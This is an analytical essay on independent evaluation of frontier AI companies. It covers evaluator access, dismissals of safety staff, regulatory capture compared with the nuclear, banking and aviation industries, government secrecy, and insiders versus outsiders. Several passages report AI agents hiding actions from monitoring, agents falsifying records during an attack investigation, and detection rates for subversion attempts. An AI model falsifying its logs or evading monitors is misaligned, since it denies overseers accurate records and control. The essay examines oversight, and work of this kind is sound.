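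OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because the information looks bad. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

The criticism of the access is fair, because an employee can usually message a colleague without asking permission. But narrow assignments have some value, because six people who spend four months on four specific claims may learn more than six who can look at everything and have no particular question. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it examines. The greater risk is that a serious problem lies outside all the assignments, and the assessors never hear about it because the employee who noticed it isn't on the list.

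### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

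OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said in a statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

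Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers dispute its explanation. Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to help evaluators might share more than the rules allow, and a company annoyed by criticism might enforce those rules more strictly than usual. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November.

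The dispute could still make evaluators' work harder. Employees can point out problems that aren't in any document, and they may keep quiet if they don't know which conversations could cost them their jobs. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help and also protect a company against genuine leaks. Charnock and colleagues add that assessment agreements could explicitly preserve whistleblowing rights.

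### When access produces evidence

Evaluators can have excellent access and still learn little that is reliable. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises this problem about the companies' recent commitments, along with the question of how to ensure the results are useful.

METR's work at Anthropic produced good evidence. The evaluator changed a setting, saw that monitoring stopped, and described a test that Anthropic could repeat. The Hugging Face investigation was harder because the evaluators had to work from incomplete records that agents had sometimes falsified. METR now wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then test an explanation, for instance by changing the conditions and seeing whether the model still misbehaved.

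It is usually easier to show that a safeguard has a flaw than to show that nothing has gone wrong. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose the records cover 90% of what the models did, and monitoring catches 80% of the attempts in those records. Monitoring would then catch 72% of all attempts, so a single attempt would have a 28% chance of escaping notice. An official would need to know both percentages to judge how reassuring a report of no attempts is.

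### Who pays, and who can publish

In ordinary financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor. Charnock and colleagues would rule out significant commercial ties between evaluators and developers, as well as payments that depend on the result. Goodfire's role shows how hard these limits can be to apply. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may suggest that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent evaluator to assess a potential buyer.

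A government could charge developers a fee to fund evaluations and choose the evaluators itself. A developer would then be unable to replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked, though it might still refuse to give evaluators access unless the law required it to do so.

Control over publication has varied even between reviews at the same company. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any confidential information beyond an agreed description of the work, but METR could discuss how much the omissions mattered. In the monitoring review that ended in August, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. For the Frontier Risk Report, each company approved which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, but METR didn't need approval for the report itself. Readers can't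 always tell where the report leaves out supporting detail.

Apollo's terms are clearer. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any omissions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish information it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which discourages OpenAI from refusing without good reason, though readers may still not learn what the employee said.

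### State audit laws

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their models.

An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its procedures, but it is poorly suited to systems that change quickly. If a developer replaces its main internal model every three months, it may adopt and retire three of the year's four models between audits. The developer also chooses its auditor.

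California legislators have considered two other schemes. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify developers' models, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That defence would give developers a reason to submit to checks, but it would also make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation. And if developers could choose among several certifiers, they might pick the most lenient.

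AB 1405, from the same year, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Officials would then know who the auditors are, but enrolment would not establish what a competent audit involves, one of the questions that the early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act left open.

### Do the findings reach a government that can act?

Public reports often reach officials late. The second review of OpenAI's monitoring ended on 11 August, and METR and Redwood announced its findings on 22 October. For those 72 days, an official who relied on published reports would not have known that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the company. The evaluators told OpenAI, so it could start fixing the flaws, but no one outside the company could check whether OpenAI was using its agents more cautiously in the meantime.

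California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR's investigation had made the scale of that attack public, though it is unclear how much the state relied on its findings. If the state did rely on them, a voluntary assessment helped a government sue a company, which might make other developers less willing to host one.

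Charnock and colleagues suggest that an assessment agreement could name in advance the government body that would hear about particularly serious or unresolved problems. The evaluators could then send it a largely unredacted report. Sending every finding to the government would be faster, but companies might show evaluators less if they expected officials to see everything. The agreement could instead require a report only in certain cases, such as when a company has left a serious monitoring flaw open for 30 days. This would give the company time to fix the flaw privately before officials heard about it. Officials would still need the legal power to act on the reports they received.

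## What does close access cost in independence and openness?

Close access to AI companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can also leave the public poorly informed, since officials often get access by promising to keep what they learn confidential.

### How access can lead to capture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, discusses several explanations for why US regulators favoured the banks before 2008. One is material interest. An official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry, or an agency may be funded by fees from the companies it regulates. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded this way, seems to have attracted banks by promising lax rules. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate new capital to look healthier than it was. Regulators may also depend on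 information they cannot check, or come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that its interests are the public's.

Access can make officials dependent on a developer and lead them to share its outlook, even if nobody offers them a job. Suppose a government evaluator joins an AI developer to examine how it monitors its research agents. Its engineers teach her to read the logs and explain anything that looks odd. After a year of sensible explanations, she may stop asking. She may also come to regard the company's usual number of false alarms and missed warnings as normal, because she has never seen another company's.

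ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, summarises Kwak's account of how a shared outlook develops. Regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, lists closeness among five concepts behind the process and proposes 33 signs in regulators' behaviour that researchers could measure.

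Capture is hard to prove. Kwak points out that a bad outcome doesn't show that a policy was bad, and that officials could offer plausible reasons for most of the financial deregulation that now looks reckless. Similarly, if government testers cleared an AI model that later caused serious harm, it would be hard to tell whether they had been too trusting or the best evidence available had been reassuring.

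Contact with the industry also has benefits. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?* reports that most of the finance professionals it interviewed thought people exaggerated the problem of capture and that regular contact was vital for effective regulation. Some of them were general counsels and chief risk officers at banks and other firms, who have an interest in saying so. But their point about contact is reasonable, since a regulator who never speaks to the industry can't learn much about it.

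### Evidence from AI policy

The most detailed interview study of capture in US AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates the US government's first agreements to test models. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They approached nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

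| Channel of influence | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Arguing that regulation would lose an AI race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Influence on academics | Funding research or supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about training data | 9 |
| Status | Treating only people who build AI as experts | 7 |
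| Influence on the media | Shaping what the press reports | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. None said that officials identified with the AI industry. But few officials had spent much time inside AI companies by early 2024, so the experts' views are weak evidence of what might happen to evaluators who work there for months.

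One congressional interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials feel they are losing. Closer access could help officials argue more effectively, but it could also draw them into technical debates when the main question is whether the company should be running a system at all.

Two newer studies use documents instead of interviews. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI dockets, mostly proposed rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, we would expect businesses to cite more than the other groups.

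This is good evidence against one kind of capture, but only in one public channel. The industry may submit some of its evidence through its trade associations, which cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies. Outsiders also can't correct what a company tells an official in private, as they can by reading and replying to a public comment.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were companies claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The study documents a lot of industry influence, but it doesn't show how often that influence changed a rule. Wei and colleagues would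 count influence as capture only if it led to a policy against the public interest.

None of these studies followed officials who gained close access to an AI company. Older industries have much longer experience of this.

### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They can look at equipment themselves instead of relying on the operator's reports. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor started a trial of on-site inspectors in 1974, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident sped up the programme's expansion. By 1981 every operating plant had inspectors.

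The inspectors usually live in nearby towns, where they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. As a precaution, the agency discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, requires them to disclose earlier relationships, and moves them after at most seven years (NRC, 2022).

Rotating inspectors between plants has drawbacks. When inspectors could stay at a plant for up to five years, NRC (1997) reported that they had less experience than in the past and that more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years. A separate official document cites an NRC estimate that an inspector who had to relocate would lose about $57,700 on average. A longer limit keeps more experience at each plant, but it gives inspectors more time to grow close to the staff.

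No American power reactor has had another accident like Three Mile Island since inspectors reached every plant. The inspectors may deserve some of the credit, but the industry also changed its training, equipment and management in the same period.

Their best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general found that agency inspectors at the plant had seen a report about the acid deposits in 2000 but had not recognised how serious they were. He also found that the agency had let the plant keep running into February 2002 in large part to spare its owner the cost of an earlier shutdown. So the inspectors on site underestimated the danger, but it was officials at a distance who gave too much weight to the company's finances. The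 NRC later improved its inspectors' training on this kind of corrosion.

### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. It had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that JPMorgan had left the traders' portfolio out of some of its regular reports to the OCC. Other reports showed that the traders had repeatedly exceeded their risk limits, but the examiners did not follow up. They learned from the press how large the bets were.

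The missing reports illustrate the completeness problem that evaluators face at AI companies. Even 65 people on site can't examine a portfolio they haven't been shown. The overlooked warnings are more worrying because the examiners already had them.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own managers, and he recommended hiring experts who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a specialist the New York Fed later hired, examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said her managers had pressed her to change her conclusion, and she later released secret recordings of meetings. The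 New York Fed denied dismissing her because of her findings, and a court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds.

The OCC moves the lead examiner at each large bank every five years or so. This rotation may stop an examiner from growing too close to a bank, but it would not have helped Segarra, whose dispute was with her own managers.

Kwak describes another way to waste access. Before the crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the big investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which allowed them to borrow more. In return, it gained new powers to oversee them, which it hardly used. Similarly, if OpenAI's proposed federal law replaced state laws but CAISI lacked the staff to use its new access, the public would lose the state laws and get very little in return.

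### Boeing's employees as regulators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether the company's aircraft meet safety rules. These employees know the designs far better than the government could at any reasonable cost, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software on each plane repeatedly pushed its nose down. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

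Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf and assign them government advisers. Managers who interfere with the employees' work risk fines. AI companies are close to a similar arrangement, since Anthropic has offered staff to work beside government evaluators. If the government accepts, it could ask for the same protections at the start instead of waiting for an accident.

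### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Does it suit AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site all year | Yes, because internal systems can change between occasional visits |
| Moving inspectors every few years | Partly, because there are few companies to move between |
| Limits on friendships with staff | Partly, because the field is small |
| Detailed technical standards | Not yet, because few exist |
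| Power to stop operations | Only if a law provides it |
| Protection for company staff who check on a regulator's behalf | Yes |

An NRC inspector can move to one of dozens of other sites without much risk to trade secrets, but CAISI tests models from only five developers, which compete fiercely. An evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know things about OpenAI's research that would be valuable to Anthropic. A government could bring evaluators back to its own offices between assignments, or send teams in which only some members have worked with the company before.

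Seven years would also be far too long in a field where a company may replace its main internal model several times a year. But very short assignments would leave little time for useful work, because it can take weeks to learn how a company's systems fit together. One compromise would be to keep a small permanent team and have a second team, with no ties to the company, repeat part of the first team's work every six months.

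Friendships between AI evaluators and company researchers are harder to regulate than those between inspectors and staff at a power station, because evaluators and researchers often share former employers, conferences and friends. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a revolving door between government and industry is likely because few credible AI policy leaders are both unaffiliated with the industry and unwilling to join it after leaving government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources make an industry prone to regulatory capture, and AI has all three.

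The biggest difference is in what an inspector can demand. The NRC can shut down a reactor, and its inspectors can check what they see against detailed requirements. AI evaluators have no such requirements, so it is easiest for them to judge a company's practice by what the company considers normal.

### Objections to classified testing

Even an independent evaluator may not be able to tell the public anything. This is already a problem with the White House's voluntary review of new models, because the White House has kept the review's framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the June order behind the framework also allows the government to classify the process for deciding which models count, and gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

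Critics object that the public can't judge a standard it can't read. The framework reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either term. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that passes has met a demanding standard or a trivial one. Nor can they tell whether officials delayed a model because of danger or politics, which was also the complaint about the order against Claude Fable 5.

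In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies as well as policy groups were worried about government secrecy, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated.

Smaller developers fear that the arrangement will favour the largest ones. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan. A small company can't easily prepare for a review when only its competitors have heard the criteria. The review also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. This spares their developers some work, but customers such as banks and hospitals may prefer a model that the government has examined.

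Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review isn't independent if the companies under review help design it. She also notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners control almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. She proposes funding a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits to test models and publish the results. That would spread expertise more widely, but the institutes would still need the companies' permission, or a law, to test models before release.

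Secrecy also helps other interest groups influence officials unnoticed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and universities. In an open process, these groups' rivals could at least see what the groups had asked for.

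### Ball's case for a public process

Dean Ball gives a more general reason for openness. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described a society as "a kind of information processing system" in which everyone works out at the same time what a new technology means. Software engineers find out what a model does to their work, teachers see what it does to homework, and security researchers look for ways to abuse it. Legislators can draw on all of this when they write a law. If the government keeps its knowledge of new models secret, a few senior officials with many other duties have to work out what the models mean alone. Ball guessed that about 20 people were building the government's policy, and that 15 of them knew little about AI.

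A problem is more likely to be noticed when many more people can look for it, even if each is less likely to spot it. As a rough calculation, if 20 officials each have a 5% chance of noticing a problem, and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If 1,000 outsiders, also working independently, each have only a 1% chance, it is almost certain that at least one will. In practice people read the same articles and make the same mistakes, so the advantage is smaller than in this calculation. Some of the outsiders who notice a weakness will want to exploit it.

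Ball's other concern is that the government could end up with a monopoly on the most capable AI. Officials would use standards they can't disclose to test models the public doesn't know exist, and might then restrict those models while continuing to use them. He thinks this would endanger civil liberties under any president. The review alone doesn't create a monopoly, because companies can release their models afterwards. But one might begin with a situation like that of spring 2026, when the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview while the White House opposed giving more organisations access.

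He called the NSA's hacking experts "quite excellent", but he objects to leaving decisions that affect everyone to so few people. He has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from the openness he wants, but his argument applies equally to a company that keeps its best model for itself.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary for the tests to work. Publishing the correct answers to questions about biological weapons would help the people that testers are trying to stop. Published questions also lose their value as tests, because they end up in training data and models then score well without the underlying ability. A developer could also train a model to stay just below a published limit.

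Results can be as sensitive as questions. A full public account of Anthropic's tests of Mythos would have listed unpatched security flaws that could be used to break into computers. Hospital patients, for example, were safer because the public did not know the details.

Theft is another serious danger. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no company or government can take the copy back. Each person with access to the weights adds to the risk. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of letting a thief in, through carelessness, bribery or blackmail. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10% a year with 10 people and almost 40% with 50. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to target government testers, who may have access to several companies' models at once.

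Companies also have secrets that are worth protecting for commercial reasons. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments to find a better way to train a model, and a competitor who learned the result could use it within weeks. Most access is voluntary, so companies would soon share less of this information with a government that couldn't keep it confidential.

These are strong reasons to protect model weights, dangerous test questions, unfixed flaws and training methods. They are much weaker reasons to hide who decides, which capabilities trigger a review, which decisions a company can appeal, and how many models officials delayed. Officials could publish the review criteria in general terms without releasing the test questions. This would still reveal something to foreign governments, and developers could design models to fall just short of triggering a review.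 But smaller companies could prepare for the review, and Congress could ask whether officials had followed their own rules.

Some findings also need to stay secret only for a limited time. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Government testers could do the same with much of what they find, and let cleared experts outside the executive branch examine the rest.

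### Publishing the research for everyone

Plan A, a radical proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together, would make special access mostly unnecessary. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Under its "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. The model weights would stay secure, even from the companies' own researchers, and so would customers' data.

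*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence by a METR staff member, supports the idea with examples from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to show companies in advance how each of its questions related to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained its models. A friend of the author compared this to having no blueprints and checking a building's security by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

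Confidentiality also limited whom the evaluators could talk to. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the companies' answers. When METR could show its findings to more people, they raised considerations the group had missed. During METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, its one evaluator went three weeks without being allowed to tell his manager how the work was going. These experiences support Ball's argument from the evaluators' side, since even skilled people think less well when they can't consult anyone.

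Full transparency would also make rules easier to enforce. Suppose a rule forbids companies to train models in ways that teach them to hide their reasoning. At present, officials would have to define this precisely and rely on each company's account of its training. If everyone could read the training code, a competitor's researchers, who would have the knowledge and the motive to look, could point out a violation the same week. Outsiders could also check that a company had not secretly trained a model to favour the company's interests when a government uses it.

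Publishing frontier AI research openly would reduce the risk of capture, because officials wouldn't need a company's goodwill to see its research, and thousands of other people could tell them if they had misread it.

The essay acknowledges that the drawbacks would be enormous. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. That lead also depends on American companies having far more computing power, but Plan A would restrict competition in computing power too. Companies might also invest less in research if competitors could copy the results for free. Slower progress might suit Plan A's aims, but safety research could suffer too.

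Planned Obsolescence does not address misuse, which may be the harder problem. Secure weights would stop a criminal from copying a model, but Plan A would let anyone run experiments that retrain it. Without some screening, a hacker could request a version trained to break into banks and study what it produced. Screening would help, but whoever decided which experiments to refuse and which results to withhold would again know things that the public did not. Published training methods would also help any government or large company with enough chips build a similar model without safeguards. As methods became more efficient, smaller groups could do the same.

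The essay predicts that governments will settle for a more limited arrangement in which third-party auditors have deeper access than they do now. Partial publication might still achieve a good deal. For example, companies could publish how they monitor their agents, which would reveal little about how to train a better model. Full publication needs an agreement with China that both countries can verify, because a country that published its research alone would bear most of the burden and could not inspect its rival's work in return.

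## Do people shape AI policy better from inside a company or from outside?

People inside an AI company know its current research and can influence how it uses its models. People outside can publish more freely, and legislators have less reason to suspect them of serving a company. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought he could achieve more outside the industry. Dean Ball joined OpenAI in 2026 because he thought he had reached the limit of what he could do from outside.

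### Why Ball joined OpenAI

Ball had already worked on AI policy in the White House and at a think tank. His argument in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier developers are a new kind of institution, and their relationship with governments and the public is still taking shape.
2. The companies will make, or at least strongly influence, some of the most important decisions about governing AI.
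3. From outside, ideas about those decisions remain "hopelessly abstract".
4. To make his ideas concrete, he therefore had to work at a frontier developer.

He applies this conclusion only to himself, and says that other people can do good AI policy work from outside.

The third step is the most debatable. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that he already had good access to people and information, but still couldn't move beyond abstract intuitions. He wanted detailed knowledge of what AI systems would be able to do in six to twelve months, and he wanted to help decide how OpenAI uses its models internally. A confidential briefing could have given him much of that knowledge, but he needed a job at the company to take part in the decisions.

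Since July, Ball has led Strategic Futures, a small team that works on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal rules. He took the job on condition that nobody at OpenAI would review his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book before publication. He still can't discuss confidential plans and might have to stay silent about lawsuits. He also expected people to hear him differently once he worked for a developer, so he hoped others would keep arguing against a government monopoly on advanced AI.

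Ball's team started a blog in August. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that the greatest long-term risk is concentration of power. A government with automated soldiers and officials, funded by the output of data centres, might no longer need its people's cooperation. The essay draws on political history and public events, so he could probably have written it before he joined. Any benefit from his access is more likely to appear in his internal work, which outsiders can't see.

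### Why Brundage left

Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years. His last job there was to advise its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. He gives three main reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to publish on subjects that were hard to write about under OpenAI's review process, although he thought some restrictions were reasonable and had helped write them. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

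He expected to know less about the latest research and have less influence over the company. But he thought public evidence was enough to show that policymakers should act urgently. He also expected them to take that message more seriously from an independent researcher, because people often dismiss it as hype when it comes from a company.

Some of the measures he wanted required no secret information, such as congressional funding for the institute that later became CAISI and for the Commerce Department bureau that controls chip exports. Like Ball, he didn't think everyone should follow him. He recommended OpenAI to many people, especially those working on safety and security, but thought policy research was more often better done outside.

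Brundage gave up his own access, but as lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* he has since argued for giving private auditors similar access.

The two choices conflict less than they seem to. Brundage had learned how OpenAI worked and given his advice, and he wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry. Ball had never worked at a frontier developer, had more to learn by joining one, and wanted to influence one company's decisions.

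### How long inside knowledge lasts

Knowledge of a company's newest model goes out of date quickly. In spring 2026, METR found that companies' internal models were two months ahead of public ones. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as some analysts estimate, that lead means internal models can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as public models can. This fits Brundage's view in 2024 that the gap between internal and public models was not large. But if automated research made progress ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's rate, and public models would be a poor guide to what companies had.

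The advantage of knowing a company's plans can last longer. Someone who knows what the company will try in its next big training run may stay ahead of the public until the resulting model comes out, perhaps six months or a year later.

Knowledge of how a company works probably lasts longest. A former employee may know which team approves internal launches, what the agents' logs record, and which questions the company is likely to avoid by answering vaguely. This could help an official write a document request long after the employee has left. But it goes out of date when a company reorganises, as OpenAI did when it divided Brundage's team among other teams after he left.

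Even recent inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. A government that acted on that warning would have been years too early.

### What employees can say in public

Some senior employees speak frankly about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade.

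These opinions about the technology reveal no trade secrets. Employees have less freedom to share the specific facts an official could act on, such as a bad test result or a safeguard a team has switched off. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information, its staff may be more careful with such facts. Ball could negotiate his independence because OpenAI wanted to hire him and he already had an audience, but a junior researcher can rarely ask for the same terms.

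An official who reads everything company insiders publish may learn that they are worried, but not which system worries them or what the company has decided to do about it.

### Why company and academic researchers disagree

Pay and shared beliefs may also affect what insiders think. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

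Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, lists three explanations that the interviewees gave:

- **Selection:** people who believe in the technology are more likely to take jobs at the companies building it.
- **Proximity:** company researchers have seen AI systems repeatedly do things that sceptics said they couldn't.
- **Hype:** companies depend on investors, so they have reasons to exaggerate.

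If proximity explains the difference, insiders' confidence is useful evidence, and officials should try to see what insiders have seen. If selection explains it, a survey of company staff mainly shows who wanted to work there. Hype is a good reason to distrust company announcements, but it is a weaker explanation for what employees said in anonymous interviews, although they might still sincerely believe something that also makes their shares more valuable.

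Academics face pressures too. One interviewee said that people in universities fear losing funding if they discuss these scenarios, and another said they risk looking like crackpots. Someone who leaves a company to become more objective may therefore face different pressures instead.

The study can't show which explanation matters most. The four former employees of frontier developers had mixed views, but they are too few to draw conclusions from. A better test would ask researchers the same questions before they joined a company, a year later, and again after they had left and sold their shares. If most already expected rapid progress before joining, that would support selection as the explanation. If they changed their minds after joining and kept their new views after leaving, proximity would look like a more likely explanation than pay.

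The sample may also exaggerate how worried AI researchers are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who already take automated research seriously may be more willing to spend an hour discussing it. One author alone developed the categories for the analysis, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to classify some of the answers.

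Individual views also varied within each group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one researcher at a frontier developer expected slow, visible change. But almost all participants favoured transparency measures, so officials don't have to decide which group is right before asking companies for more information.

### Does a company listen to its policy staff?

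Brundage's experience suggests that working inside a company sometimes gives people influence. He says his teams started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outside experts look for ways to make a model misbehave, and led the work on the company's first several system cards. Yet when he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, so they may have agreed with him without having fixed the problems.

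Ball expected to join an internal committee that decides policy and some of the company's own rules. He also said he would consider leaving if his team turned out to be "window dressing" with no effect on what OpenAI does. An early test of the team's influence is OpenAI's policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. In September, Ball told Axios that the company had no formal policy and called this "the big issue". OpenAI said it was working on one. A policy with firm deadlines that applied to embarrassing incidents would suggest that his team had some influence, though pressure after the attack on Hugging Face could also explain it.

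Lobbying offers another test, because a separate team handles it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores has a stake in the dispute, since a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president had campaigned against him. Ball, who favours private audits, has himself criticised badly specified requirements. But if OpenAI's lobbyists opposed every binding audit, legislators would have good reason to ask whether Ball's work represented the company's position. Ball is free to disagree in public, which would make the conflict visible but would not give him the power to settle it.

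### The employees' letter and joint research

Employees can also speak publicly as a group without resigning. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated research, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch. According to Field, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research".

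OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. This made it safer to sign but weaker evidence of dissent, because the signatories were asking for something their employers supported. The letter contained no test results or internal plans. It was useful to officials mainly as evidence that concern about automated research was widespread inside the companies and shared by their leaders. Because the signatories asked for tools and not an immediate slowdown, people could sign whether or not they favored slowing down.

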